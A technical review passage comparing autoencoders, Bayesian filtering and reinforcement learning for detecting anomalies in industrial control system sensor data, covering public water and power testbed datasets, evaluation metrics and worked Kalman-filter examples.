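# Detecting anomalies in industrial control system sensor data: autoencoders, reinforcement learning and Bayesian filtering compared

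## Control systems, their sensor data and what a detector must do

An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the computers, networks, sensors and actuators that run the physical process in a plant such as a waterworks or power station. NIST, the US standards institute, classes these systems as a kind of operational technology (OT), meaning programmable systems that monitor or change the physical world. An ICS continuously produces time-stamped sensor readings and actuator states, known as telemetry. Anomaly detection tries to detect from this telemetry when the plant has stopped behaving normally, because a part has failed or somebody is interfering with it. Autoencoders, Bayesian filters and reinforcement learning are three approaches to this task, and all start from the same telemetry.

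### From the tank to the archive

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a small working treatment plant in Singapore, built for security research. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes how data move through it. In the first of its six stages, a level transmitter, LIT-101, measures the depth of water in the raw-water tank. A ring network carries the reading to that stage's programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives actuators in a repeating cycle. The actuators in this stage include a motorised inlet valve, MV-101, and a pump, P-101, which sends water to the second stage. A separate star-shaped network links the six PLCs to the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) workstation, which collects their data for the operators. The historian, the plant's data archive,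 stores a value for every signal once a second. Goh and colleagues chose that interval because they assumed nobody could launch a significant attack in less than a second. Any change that begins and ends between two entries is therefore missing from the data available to a model trained on the archive.

The PLC that acts on a reading may not be the one that took it. *Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (Taormina, Galelli and colleagues, 2018) describes an example in C-Town, the simulated water network used in the 2017 BATADAL competition, where PLC1 runs two pumps according to the level of a tank that PLC2 monitors. The level reading has to cross a communications network before the pumps can respond, so a problem on that link can disrupt them as badly as a broken sensor.

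Engineers commonly sort this equipment into levels using the Purdue model. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies used the model in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* to show where plants already use machine learning or might use it. The table below condenses their table.

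| Level | Equipment | Example use of a model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of training data |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection |
| 2 | SCADA, operator screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to operators |
| 3 | Historian, site-wide systems | Maintenance forecasts from stored data |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Joint analysis of plant and office data, including threat detection |

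The boundaries are loose. Yun (2021), presenting a Korean testbed called HAI, draws its historians at level 2.

A detector inside a PLC works close to the sensor, but it has little computing power and probably receives only one stage's signals. A detector at level 2 or 3 can compare signals from the whole plant, but it depends on the data that the lower levels pass up. In some BATADAL attacks, the organisers also altered the readings that reached SCADA, and Taormina and colleagues warn that SCADA data may not be fully reliable. For models that run outside the control network, CISA recommends that the plant push data out to them, so that they need no standing connection back in. It also advises operators to check such systems for delay and to keep a fallback to conventional automation or manual control.

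### Why a model of normal operation can work

The signals in a plant constrain one another. Water gives the plainest case. For a tank of constant cross-section A and level L, Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, write the conservation of mass as

A · dL/dt = total inflow − total outflow.

In a tank of 2 square metres, a net inflow of 0.6 cubic metres an hour raises the level by 5 millimetres a minute. If the flow meters show that inflow but the measured level stays constant, an instrument is wrong, water is escaping, or somebody has altered the data. Each reading may look normal on its own. Pump state and flow are also related, since a running pump passes roughly its nominal flow and a stopped one passes none.

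Control logic also links the signals. Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis*, plotted SWaT's first stage and found that the same valve and pump settings keep recurring, each with its own pattern of sensor movement. A rising tank level is normal when the inlet is open and the pump is off, but needs explaining when the inlet is shut. Whether a reading is normal can also depend on the time of day. Taormina and colleagues give the example of large volumes leaving a town's tanks at night, when demand is low. Fixed limits on single sensors miss cases like these, but a model that has learned how the signals move together might catch them.

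The chance of catching an attack through physical relations depends on the plant's instruments. Nijsse and colleagues point out that these relations hold only where the plant has meters, and that switching a pump or valve can briefly break them. They cite an audit by Cho and colleagues in which relations mined from SWaT's data flagged only 13 to 16 of 36 attacks. Some attacks affected stages that lacked the relevant meters, and others stayed within normal variation.

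The supply of data also favours learning what is normal over learning what an attack looks like. A historian that logs once a second adds 86,400 samples a day, nearly all of them routine. A single plant has virtually no labelled attacks, according to Nijsse and colleagues, and Woo and colleagues add that the few available go out of date as attackers change their methods. Boggia, Teixeira de Lima and Malaescu (2025), in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, point out that many anomalies have never happened before, so nobody can show a model examples in advance. Supervised methods, which train on labelled examples of both normal and anomalous data, often do better where good labels exist, according to the same paper, but plants mostly lack such labels.

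### Faults, attacks, telemetry and traffic

A fault is an unintended failure, such as a stuck sensor or a leaking valve, while an attack is deliberate. Both can produce identical telemetry, such as a frozen level reading. Taormina and colleagues note that different attacks can also produce the same low water level, so it is hard to tell one attack from another. An alarm from sensor data is therefore evidence of an anomaly, and finding the cause is a separate task.

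Faults also occur in data treated as clean. iTrust's *Water Distribution (WaDi)*, the home page of a second Singapore testbed, lists a 2023 recording without attacks for which the operators held one tank's flow at zero to avoid triggering its faulty sensor. Most well-known datasets label only attacks, but one in the IEEE DataPort repository, recorded on a water-distribution testbed, also includes physical faults.

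That dataset also keeps physical measurements and network traffic in separate files. The physical measurements, or telemetry, record what the process did or appeared to do. For the network traffic at SWaT, Goh and colleagues logged source and destination addresses, protocol, function codes and transmitted values. A worn pump affects the process, so detectors that work on telemetry can catch it. They will usually miss an intruder who is only looking around until something physical changes, because the intruder may leave traces in the traffic but none in the tank levels.

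### Model, residual, score, threshold, alarm

Very different detectors share one sequence of steps. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, write it in a notation that covers most of them:

- ŷₜ = F(Xₜ). A model F takes recent observations Xₜ and produces an expected value ŷₜ for the reading at time t.
- rₜ = yₜ − ŷₜ. The residual is the gap between the actual reading yₜ and the expected one, with one entry per signal.
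- sₜ = g(r₁, …, rₜ). A scoring rule g turns the residuals so far into a single number, the anomaly score.
- aₜ = 1 if sₜ > τ, and 0 otherwise. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds the threshold τ.

Suppose a model predicts that LIT-101 will read 612 millimetres, but the sensor reads 640, leaving a residual of 28 millimetres. If residuals on this signal normally spread by about 4 millimetres, this one is seven times the usual error and would exceed most thresholds.

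Models differ mainly in where the expected value comes from. A forecasting model predicts the next reading from earlier ones, and its residual is the prediction error. A reconstruction model takes in the current readings and tries to rebuild them, and its residual is the reconstruction error. A Bayesian filter's residual is the innovation, the measurement minus the filter's one-step prediction. Shi and colleagues also count violations of a rule, such as the mass balance above, as residuals. All of these rely on the assumption that a model trained on plenty of normal data should make small errors on normal data and larger ones on anything else. Boggia and colleagues state this assumption explicitly for forecasting and reconstruction. It is plausible but not guaranteed, because a model flexible enough to rebuild any input will also rebuild readings from an attack.

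The later steps look like bookkeeping, but they can decide the result. With dozens of signals, somebody has to choose how to combine the residuals. Averaging them lets one badly wrong sensor vanish among fifty good ones. Giving each signal its own threshold, and raising the alarm if any one exceeds it, has the opposite weakness: with 51 independent signals, each tripping on 0.1% of normal samples, about 5% of normal samples would set off an alarm. Shi and colleagues use a score that takes account of how the residuals normally vary:

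e = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ),

where μ is the average residual in normal operation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each residual varies and which ones vary together. An error of 5 millimetres on a signal that normally strays by 1 then counts for far more than an error of 20 on a signal that normally strays by 20. The scoring rule may also draw on past residuals. Smoothing over a minute removes single-sample blips and usually delays the alarm.

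Practitioners usually set the threshold τ by running the detector on normal data it was not trained on and choosing a value near the top of the resulting scores. A threshold at the 99.5th percentile should flag 0.5% of normal samples, provided that future normal data resemble the data used to set it.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Researchers grade detectors by comparing alarms with labels, usually sample by sample. Take an invented test recording of 10,000 samples, 500 of them from attacks:

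| | Attack samples | Normal samples |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 190 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,310 |

Precision is the share of flagged samples that are attacks, here 400 of 590, or 68%. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of attack samples that the detector flags, here 400 of 500, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.73, and falls towards zero if either does. The false-positive rate is the share of normal samples flagged, here 190 of 9,500, or 2%. At one sample a second, that is 1,728 flagged seconds in a normal day, though they tend to arrive in clumps. CISA warns that erroneous alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error.

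Unlike recall and the false-positive rate, precision and F1 depend on how common attacks are. If the number of attack samples falls from 500 to 50 and the detector stays the same, it flags 40 attack samples and the same 190 normal ones, so precision drops to 17% and F1 to 0.29. Attacks on a real plant may be years apart, which makes them much rarer than in any benchmark, so the same detector's precision and F1 would be lower still.

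An F1 score also needs a baseline for comparison. A detector that flags every sample has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of samples that are attacks. In the comparison by Woo and colleagues, an older method that draws a boundary around the normal data seems to have flagged nearly every test sample in the WADI dataset. It scores 100% recall, 5.77% precision and an F1 of 10.91%, and 5.78% of the test samples are attacks.

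AUC (area under the curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack sample scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. If two attack samples score 5 and 2, and three normal ones score 0, 1 and 3, the attack sample has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Because AUC averages over every threshold, including ones no operator would tolerate, Shi and colleagues also report recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

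A detector with a high AUC can still raise more false alarms than its threshold was meant to allow. Shi and colleagues used a neural network to predict each sensor in the HAI data from related sensors, then applied two scoring rules to the residuals. The rule with the higher AUC (0.890 against 0.842) caught 72.1% of attack samples but flagged 2.19% of normal samples at a threshold meant to flag 0.5%. The other rule flagged 0.51% of normal samples but caught only 38.4% of attack samples. Which rule is preferable depends on who has to respond to the alarms.

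Counting by sample also has a weakness, because long attacks count for more than short ones. Yun compares a detector that catches ten anomalous seconds with no false alarms to one that catches six seconds and adds three false ones. The first has higher precision and recall, but the second is better at signalling the example's three separate anomalies, which is arguably what an operator wants.

### The public datasets

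Four datasets recur throughout the research, three from physical testbeds and one from a simulation. The shares below refer to test data.

| Dataset | Signals | Attack-free data | Test data | Attack share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 51 | 7 days | 4 days | 12.1% |
| WADI | 123 | 14 days | 2 days | 5.8% |
| HAI | 78 (release 21.03) | 11 days | 5 days | 4.0% (86-signal version) |
| BATADAL | 43 | 1 year | 3 months | just under 20% |

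SWaT produces five gallons of filtered water a minute. The 2015 recording began with empty tanks, so its first five or six hours show the plant filling up. Sources differ on the number of attacks. Goh and colleagues count 36, iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page gives 41, and Boggia and colleagues find 35 labelled stretches in the data. They put the longest stretch at 35,900 samples, about ten hours, which is roughly two-thirds of all the attack samples in the test set. A detector's sample-by-sample recall on SWaT therefore depends largely on how much of that stretch it flags.

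WADI is a water-distribution testbed with reservoirs, booster pumps and consumer tanks, and it can take its water from SWaT. iTrust lists 15 attacks over two days. A corrected 2019 release dropped readings from periods when the plant was unstable, so results from before and after that release may not be comparable. Some papers report 127 signals, whereas iTrust lists 123.

HAI is the only one of the four with power-plant equipment. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *HAI 1.0*, describe a turbine, a boiler and a water-treatment rig joined through a hardware-in-the-loop simulator, a computer model that exchanges signals with real machines as if it were the rest of the plant. The 20.07 release has 59 signals and 38 attacks, and 21.03 has 78 signals and 50 attacks. The team's repository page, icsdataset's *HIL-based Augmented ICS (HAI) Security Dataset*, lists 86 signals and 58 attacks for 22.04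 and describes those attacks as much harder to detect. Papers do not always make clear which release they used. Woo and colleagues report 86 signals, as in 22.04, but 50 attacks, as in 21.03.

The BATADAL data come from a simulation of C-Town, a water network with 429 pipes, seven tanks, 11 pumps and nine PLCs. Readings are hourly, so an attack lasting a few minutes could fall between two samples. Competitors received a year of attack-free data and a second file, about six months long according to WaterFutures' *BATADAL (BATtle of the Attack Detection ALgorithms)*. The second file contained seven attacks covering 492 hours, which were only partly labelled. The test file contained seven more, covering 407 hours. The organisers based half of each score on speed of detection and half on the average of recall and the true-negative rate (one minus the false-positive rate). They note that a detector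 permanently in alarm scores 0.75 under this formula, and one that never raises an alarm scores 0.25. They chose this weighting because they judged a missed attack worse than a false alarm.

All four have known flaws as tests, and even their lowest attack share is far above what a working plant would expect to see.

### What the three methods propose

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild normal readings, so it should rebuild unfamiliar readings badly. Bayesian filtering keeps a running probability estimate of the plant's hidden state, uses it to predict the next measurement, and treats an unusually large innovation (the difference between the actual and predicted measurements) as grounds for an alarm. Reinforcement learning mostly applies to the last stage of detection, where it trains a rule for when to raise an alarm, or where to set the threshold, by rewarding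 good outcomes and penalising missed attacks and false alarms.

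## The case for autoencoders: learn normal operation from data

An autoencoder learns from the routine data in a plant's historian, so it needs neither labelled attacks nor equations of the process. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019) argue in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* that modelling a complex process by hand takes a lot of time and a deep understanding of the plant, and scales badly. In *Deep anomaly detection for industrial systems*, a case study from GE Research, Xue, Yan and colleagues (2020) add that the normal data doesn't need labelling by hand either, because engineers can identify normal periods from maintenance records.

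A single network can also cover every signal at once. SWaT's 51 signals form 1,275 pairs, far too many for engineers to write a rule for each. Many of the relations between signals are nonlinear. For example, the flow through an open valve rises roughly with the square root of the pressure across it, and stops when the valve shuts, whatever the pressure. An autoencoder can learn these relations from examples.

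### From raw readings to an alarm

Signals need to be scaled before training, because a SWaT tank level runs to hundreds of millimetres while a valve state is a small whole number, and the levels would otherwise dominate training. In *Lightweight Long Short-Term Memory Variational Auto-Encoder for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Fährmann, Damer and colleagues (2022) subtracted each signal's training mean and divided by its training standard deviation, and used the same values to scale the test data. They discarded the first six hours of the recording, when the plant was still settling. They also dropped 15 of the 51 signals, using Kravchik and Shabtai's test for signals whose distribution shifts between recordings.

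Dropping unstable signals reduces false alarms, but the detector can then catch tampering with the dropped signals only through its effects on other signals. Kravchik and Shabtai also recommend comparing the training data with the test data where both exist, but a working plant can't do this in advance. Their fallback is to compare the first half of the normal data with the second.

The next step is to cut the data into windows, because a single sample cannot show whether a level is rising or falling. A window of w consecutive samples slides along the recording one sample at a time, so k samples give k − w + 1 windows. Nijsse and colleagues use ten samples per window, which gives 510 numbers per window for SWaT's 51 signals. Fährmann and colleagues tried windows of 2 to 32 samples and got their best results with four. Longer windows capture slower changes but make it harder to tell when an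 anomaly began, since an alarm applies to the whole window and the first anomalous sample may be anywhere in it.

The encoder E then compresses the window x into a short code z, and the decoder D tries to rebuild the window from the code:

z = E(x), x̂ = D(z).

*From Patterns to Threats* (2026) uses an autoencoder with layers of 38, 24, 12, 6, 12, 24 and 38 units. The hidden layers apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and lets the network represent nonlinear relations. The output layer has no ReLU because standardised readings can be negative.

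The method works because the middle layer is narrow. Six numbers cannot carry 38 independent readings, so the network can rebuild the readings only by using the relationships between them. If a pump's state and its flow always agree in normal data, the code needs to store only one fact for both. No code then matches a stopped pump with flow, so the decoder tends to produce a consistent pair, such as a running pump with flow, which leaves an error on at least one of the two signals.

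Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce the mean squared error over normal windows,

L = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²,

where n is the number of values in the window. The assumption that those windows really are normal matters, and *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compares eleven detectors on SWaT when it fails.

In the simplest version, the same mean squared error serves as the anomaly score during detection. Choosing the rule for raising an alarm requires no examples of attacks. Nijsse and colleagues set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of the errors on clean validation data, and *PhaseNet++* (2026), another SWaT detector, uses the 99th percentile of validation scores. Kravchik and Shabtai also require the score to stay above the threshold for several samples in a row. They choose the threshold and this minimum duration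 together to keep false alarms on validation data below a fixed limit.

### Scaling the errors as well as the inputs

Mean squared error, unlike a score weighted by the residuals' covariance, ignores how large each signal's errors normally are. Suppose a plant has one noisy sensor, with normal reconstruction errors of up to 0.5, and one quiet sensor, with normal errors of about 0.01. Then somebody tampers with the quiet one:

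| | Noisy sensor | Quiet sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Normal error | up to 0.5 | about 0.01 |
| Error now | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Error now ÷ normal error | 0.2 | 30 |

If the noisy sensor's error is 0.1 and the quiet sensor's is 0.30, the mean squared error is (0.1² + 0.30²) / 2 = 0.05. In normal operation it can reach (0.5² + 0.01²) / 2, or about 0.125, when the noisy sensor's error rises to 0.5. A threshold high enough to avoid false alarms in normal operation will therefore miss an error thirty times the quiet sensor's usual size.

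Standardising the inputs does not fix this, because signals that vary equally can still differ in how well the network rebuilds them, and so in the size of their normal errors. Kravchik and Shabtai instead divide each signal's error by the largest error on that signal in the training data, then use the largest of these ratios as the score. In the example, the score jumps to 30, while no training sample can score above 1.

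A signal that hardly moves in training gets a tiny divisor, so the division can make its first harmless change look enormous. SWaT's pump P-201 has such a signal. Xue and colleagues found that the pump's state stayed constant throughout normal operation and began to oscillate after several attacks. Setting a minimum value for the divisor limits the effect but makes detection somewhat less sensitive to changes in quiet signals.

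### LSTM, variational and forecasting networks

A plain autoencoder treats a window as one long list of numbers and must learn from the data which values follow which. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network processes the samples in order and carries an internal state from each to the next, with learned gates that control how much of the state to keep. It applies the same weights at every step, so a longer window does not make the network bigger. By contrast, Kravchik and Shabtai's plain autoencoder for BATADAL grew from 67 kilobytes to about 21 megabytes when they lengthened the window from one sample to 18.

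A variational autoencoder (VAE) changes the code instead. For each element of the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random draw z = μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise. Training then minimises

L = reconstruction error + D_KL(q(z|x) ‖ N(0, I)).

The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises differences between the code's distribution q and a standard normal distribution. Because the decoder is trained on randomly drawn codes, nearby codes come to produce similar readings. Fährmann and colleagues expect this to reduce overfitting, in which the network memorises its training data.

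It is less clear whether using a VAE helps detection. Kravchik and Shabtai tested many VAE configurations on BATADAL and found that their reconstructions were less precise than those of plain autoencoders. Average F1 was between 0.690 and 0.773 for the VAEs and between 0.864 and 0.889 for plain autoencoders, depending on window length.

Forecasting networks replace the reconstruction with a prediction from the previous T readings:

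x̂ₜ = f(xₜ₋T, …, xₜ₋₁).

A forecaster never receives the reading under test, so it cannot copy a false value from input to output, as an autoencoder might. But it can still make very accurate forecasts by repeating the last value, because tank levels barely change in a second. This works even during an attack, once the false values have entered the input window. Kravchik and Shabtai had this problem when they modelled signals one at a time, and their networks caught mainly abrupt changes. Forecasting further ahead detected more attacks but also produced more false positives.

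Xue and colleagues compared several forecasters on SWaT. They gave each on/off or multi-position setting a learned vector, as language models do with words, because numbering the positions would impose an arbitrary order. An LSTM with two minutes of history reached an AUC of 0.838, and a fully connected network with ten seconds of history reached 0.874. The LSTM improved to 0.881 when it predicted the discrete settings as well as the continuous readings, so the choice of what to predict mattered at least as much as the type of network.

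### What the early studies found

Taormina and Galelli (2018), in *Deep-Learning Approach to the Detection and Localization of Cyber-Physical Attacks*, trained an autoencoder only on BATADAL's normal data. The autoencoder detected every attack in the competition's datasets, including those that corrupted the data. Kravchik and Shabtai give its F1 score as 0.886. According to the method's code page, *AutoEncoders for Event Detection (AEED)*, it spots inconsistencies in the physical relationships and spatial correlation among readings, which helps explain how it could catch concealed attacks. If an attacker replays an old level for one tank, nearby pressures and flows still respond to the true level, so they are inconsistent with the replayed one.

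Kravchik and Shabtai's own study is more useful for judging autoencoders, because it compares them with simpler and more complicated methods on three datasets. They tried LSTM, variational and noise-trained versions, and the simplest design performed best. In that design, one layer enlarges the input, the next compresses it to half the input's original size, and a decoder restores it. They compared this autoencoder with principal component analysis (PCA) and a one-dimensional convolutional network (1D CNN), which forecasts by sliding small filters along the time axis.

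PCA is the natural baseline. It finds the few straight-line directions along which normal data vary most, projects each sample onto them, and rebuilds the sample from the projection. An autoencoder with only linear layers, fully trained, ends up using the same directions. The gap between PCA and an ordinary autoencoder is therefore a rough measure of what nonlinearity adds. These are the best F1 scores in the study:

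| Method | BATADAL | SWaT | WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.919 | 0.844 | 0.750 |
| 1D CNN | 0.833 | 0.871 | 0.714 |
| PCA, single samples | 0.875 | 0.817 | 0.653 |
| PCA, windows | no gain | 0.879 | 0.683 |
| Autoencoder on frequencies | 0.937 | 0.873 | not suitable |

The autoencoder beats the better PCA version by 0.044 on BATADAL and 0.067 on WADI, but loses to it by 0.035 on SWaT. Kravchik and Shabtai were "very surprised" by how well PCA did, and suggest that many of the relations among SWaT's signals are linear. They sensibly recommend trying PCA before any neural network, since PCA also trains faster and its single-sample model for BATADAL was only 6 kilobytes. These results only partly support the claim that plants need nonlinear models, because the need varies by plant.

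The autoencoder in the last row of the table takes the strength of each signal's main frequencies as input instead of the raw values. This approach suits plants with a regular cycle. WADI follows consumer demand and has no stable production cycle, so Kravchik and Shabtai judged the approach unsuitable there.

One BATADAL entrant did better than any of these, scoring an F1 of 0.97 by reconstructing the simulation behind the competition. Kravchik and Shabtai left it out of their comparison because a real plant has no simulator to reconstruct. Still, the result suggests that anyone with good equations for their plant should use them.

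Errors on individual signals also help locate a problem. In SWaT's first attack, somebody opened the inlet valve MV-101 to overfill the tank, and the 1D CNN flagged the valve, the inflow meter, the level sensor and the pump P-101. An operator would know where to look but not which of the four went wrong first. On BATADAL, the autoencoder's largest errors included the signal under direct attack in four of seven cases, while the 1D CNN's included it in none.

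### A small network and its limits

Fährmann and colleagues built an LSTM variational autoencoder small enough for embedded devices. The smallest version, for SWaT, compresses windows of four samples into a 16-number code and has 17,348 parameters, or adjustable weights, which take up about 68 kilobytes. The largest, for WADI, has 384,752 parameters. The better of the two SWaT versions trained in 38 minutes on one graphics card. The smallest earlier network with published figures needed 16 hours on eight data-centre graphics cards.

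On SWaT, the best F1 was 84.46%, with 89.88% precision and 79.65% recall. The abstract's figure of 82.16% of anomalies detected comes from a different threshold, at which precision falls to 73.91%. That second threshold was the 99th percentile of the training errors, so it should flag about 1% of normal data. The reported precision and recall imply that it flagged roughly 4% of normal data.

The network did much worse on WADI. Its best F1 there was 43.72%, with recall of 31.25%, so it missed more than two-thirds of the attack samples. Kravchik and Shabtai reached an F1 of 75.0% on the same dataset, but they changed the window length and the way they set the threshold from one dataset to another. Fährmann and colleagues regard that as a sign of overfitting and kept both fixed. A plant without labelled attacks could not tune a detector against them, so the lower score may be closer to what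 it should expect. The two networks also differ, so tuning may not explain the whole gap.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some of the strongest recent results come from changes after the reconstruction step. *Unsupervised cyber-physical intrusion detection and localization in water distribution systems* (2026) pairs a convolutional autoencoder, trained only on normal data, with a cumulative-sum chart. The chart subtracts a fixed allowance from each error and keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero. With an allowance of 1, a single error of 1.5 adds only 0.5 to the total, but if the error persists, the total reaches an alarm level of 5 after ten steps. On version 2.0 of the BATADAL data, the method detected 23 of 25 attacks with no false alarms and an average delay of 14 minutes. It uses supervisory and communication data as well as process readings, so the autoencoder alone does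 not explain these results.

Scores on SWaT have changed less. Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Based on Cross-Domain Representation Learning*, treat each device as a node in a graph and forecast its behaviour from both sensor values and network traffic. Their detector reached an F1 of 84.88% and flagged 3.07% of normal samples. That F1 is about the same as that of Kravchik and Shabtai's 2019 autoencoder and slightly below that of their windowed PCA, although the two teams sampled the data differently.

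Zhan and colleagues report much lower scores for nine rival detectors, but eight of those have the same recall, 99.99%, and an F1 close to 75%. This similarity probably comes more from shared test settings than from the detectors being equally good. One of the eight is USAD, a pair of autoencoders trained against each other. It scores 75.01% in this comparison, whereas Fährmann and colleagues list two earlier results for it, 79% and 84.60%. Differences of a few points between papers therefore mean little, and some scoring rules also inflate results.

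There is less evidence from outside the testbeds. In *Enhancing Pharmaceutical Batch Processes Monitoring* (2025), an LSTM autoencoder with a threshold that tracked the recent median error outperformed PCA on data from a GlaxoSmithKline production plant. In *A Deep Learning Approach for False Data Injection Attacks Detection* (2025), Giorgeschi, Carminati and colleagues used real water levels from Italy's Mincio River but had to add synthetic attacks.

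Other researchers have started to combine autoencoders with knowledge of the plant. In *Physics-Augmented Autoencoder-Based Cyber-Attack Detection for Critical Water Infrastructure*, Petrovic, Stojanovic and Saukh (2025) add physical constraints and control logic to an autoencoder and train it with simulated attacks. They report a substantial improvement in resilience. The method loses some of its original appeal, however, because someone must now supply the physics and devise the attacks to simulate.

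### Can the network rebuild an anomaly too?

Training an autoencoder makes its reconstruction errors small on normal data but doesn't ensure that they are large on other data. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that an autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct some anomalies, no matter how far they are from the training data.

The proof is shortest for PCA. Let the columns of V be the directions that PCA keeps, each of unit length and at right angles to the others, so that VᵀV = I. PCA rebuilds a sample x, written as a row of numbers, as xVVᵀ. Now take any point made up only of those directions, a = cVᵀ. Its reconstruction is

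aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a,

so the error is zero, and it stays zero however large c becomes.

Suppose two flow meters on the same pipe always agree in normal data, at values between 0 and 10, so a one-number code can store the shared value. If the meters read 5 and 7, the network rebuilds them as 6 and 6, and the errors reveal the disagreement. If both read 1,000, the network rebuilds them perfectly and the anomaly is missed. Bouman and Heskes prove that the same failure can occur in a simple ReLU network, and they find it experimentally in more complex nonlinear networks, including some with very narrow codes.

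An ordinary high limit on either meter would catch a reading of 1,000, so these failures matter less in a plant that keeps its conventional alarms. Anomalies that fall between normal states are harder to catch. Suppose a reactor runs either at 40 degrees and 2 bar or at 80 degrees and 6 bar. A network that links the two states with a line may also reconstruct 60 degrees and 4 bar accurately, even though the reactor never holds steady there in normal operation. Neither reading would break a sensor limit. Bouman and Heskes also found this kind of interpolation between groups of normal data.

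Making the code smaller is the obvious response, but it can backfire. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail*, describe two opposite failures. A network with too much capacity can rebuild anomalies and miss them, while one with too little loses legitimate variation and raises false alarms. Their remedy is to disturb normal samples on purpose during training. For a normal sample s and a disturbed copy s̃, with reconstruction ŝ, they add the penalty

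d(ŝ, s) + max(0, α·d(s̃, s) − d(ŝ, s̃)),

where d measures distance and α sets how strongly to separate the two. The first term pulls the reconstruction towards the clean sample, and the second pushes it away from the disturbed one. This needs no labelled anomalies. However, the guarantee covers only disturbances like those used in training, and the tests were on images and heart recordings, not on plant data.

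Attacks designed to look like noise pose a related problem. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) argues that networks with many parameters may reconstruct subtle manipulations with little error. Kravchik and Shabtai's evasion tests on SWaT were more encouraging, though they covered only attacks already in the dataset.

Autoencoders are useful despite this objection, although it rules out any guarantee. Kravchik and Shabtai's version flagged 80% of attack samples on SWaT and 68% on WADI. A large error is reasonable evidence that something has changed, but a small one is much weaker evidence that the system is operating normally. Engineers can measure part of what an autoencoder misses without attack data, by adding a growing offset to one signal at a time in held-out normal recordings and noting how large it gets before it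 triggers the alarm.

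## The case for Bayesian filtering: predict the plant's state and test the error

A Bayesian filter calculates the uncertainty of each prediction along with the prediction itself, which gives the expected size of its next error. An engineer can therefore choose a false-alarm probability first and look up the matching threshold in a standard statistical table, whereas an autoencoder's threshold is set by observing how large its errors usually are. The filter also needs little computation, because each new sample takes a few matrix multiplications and the only past information required is the latest estimate. Both advantages depend on a good model of the plant, so much of the debate over Bayesian filtering is about how to get one.

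### A model with a hidden state

A Bayesian filter separates the plant's true condition, called the state, from the noisy readings that sensors give of it. The linear version of the model has two equations:

xₜ = F xₜ₋₁ + B uₜ₋₁ + wₜ

yₜ = H xₜ + vₜ

- xₜ is the hidden state at time t, a list of n numbers such as true levels and temperatures.
- uₜ₋₁ holds the known inputs, such as pump and valve settings.
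- yₜ holds the m sensor readings.
- The matrix F describes how the state changes by itself, B how the inputs change it, and H how the readings depend on it.
- wₜ is process noise, which stands for disturbances and small errors in the model. It has mean zero and covariance Q.
- vₜ is measurement noise, with mean zero and covariance R.

For a tank with a base of 2 square metres, the state is the true level and the input is the net volume of water that flows in each minute. F and H are both 1, and B is ½ because each cubic metre raises the level by half a metre.

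The user also has to choose Q and R. *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables Using Distributed Deformation Sensing* (2026) suggests taking initial values for Q and R from the sensors' specifications and a stretch of normal data, then adjusting them until the filter's calculated uncertainty matches its actual errors. *COGNOS* (2025), a method for smoothing the output of other detectors, notes that a small Q removes noise well but makes the estimate lag behind sudden changes.

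### Predict, compare, correct

The Kalman filter is the exact Bayesian filter for this model when both kinds of noise are Gaussian. It repeats three steps for every sample. First it predicts the state and the uncertainty of that prediction:

x̂ₜ⁻ = F x̂ₜ₋₁ + B uₜ₋₁, Pₜ⁻ = F Pₜ₋₁ Fᵀ + Q.

The hat marks an estimate, the minus sign marks a value calculated before the new reading arrives, and P is the covariance of the estimate's error. Next the filter compares the prediction with the reading:

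rₜ = yₜ − H x̂ₜ⁻, Σₜ = H Pₜ⁻ Hᵀ + R.

Here rₜ is the innovation and Σₜ is the covariance it should have, which combines doubt about the state with noise in the sensor. Finally the filter corrects its estimate:

Kₜ = Pₜ⁻ Hᵀ Σₜ⁻¹, x̂ₜ = x̂ₜ⁻ + Kₜ rₜ, Pₜ = (I − Kₜ H) Pₜ⁻,

where I is the identity matrix. The gain K decides how far to move towards the new reading. It is large when the prediction is uncertain and small when the sensor is noisy.

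For example, a filter might track a single level, in millimetres, that wanders at random with process variance 1, using a sensor with noise variance 2. If the prediction variance is 2, the innovation variance is 2 + 2 = 4, the gain is 2/4 = 0.5, and the correction cuts the variance of the estimate to (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1. The next prediction adds the process variance of 1, which brings the variance back to 2. The filter has therefore settled, and each correction moves the estimate halfway from the prediction to the new reading.

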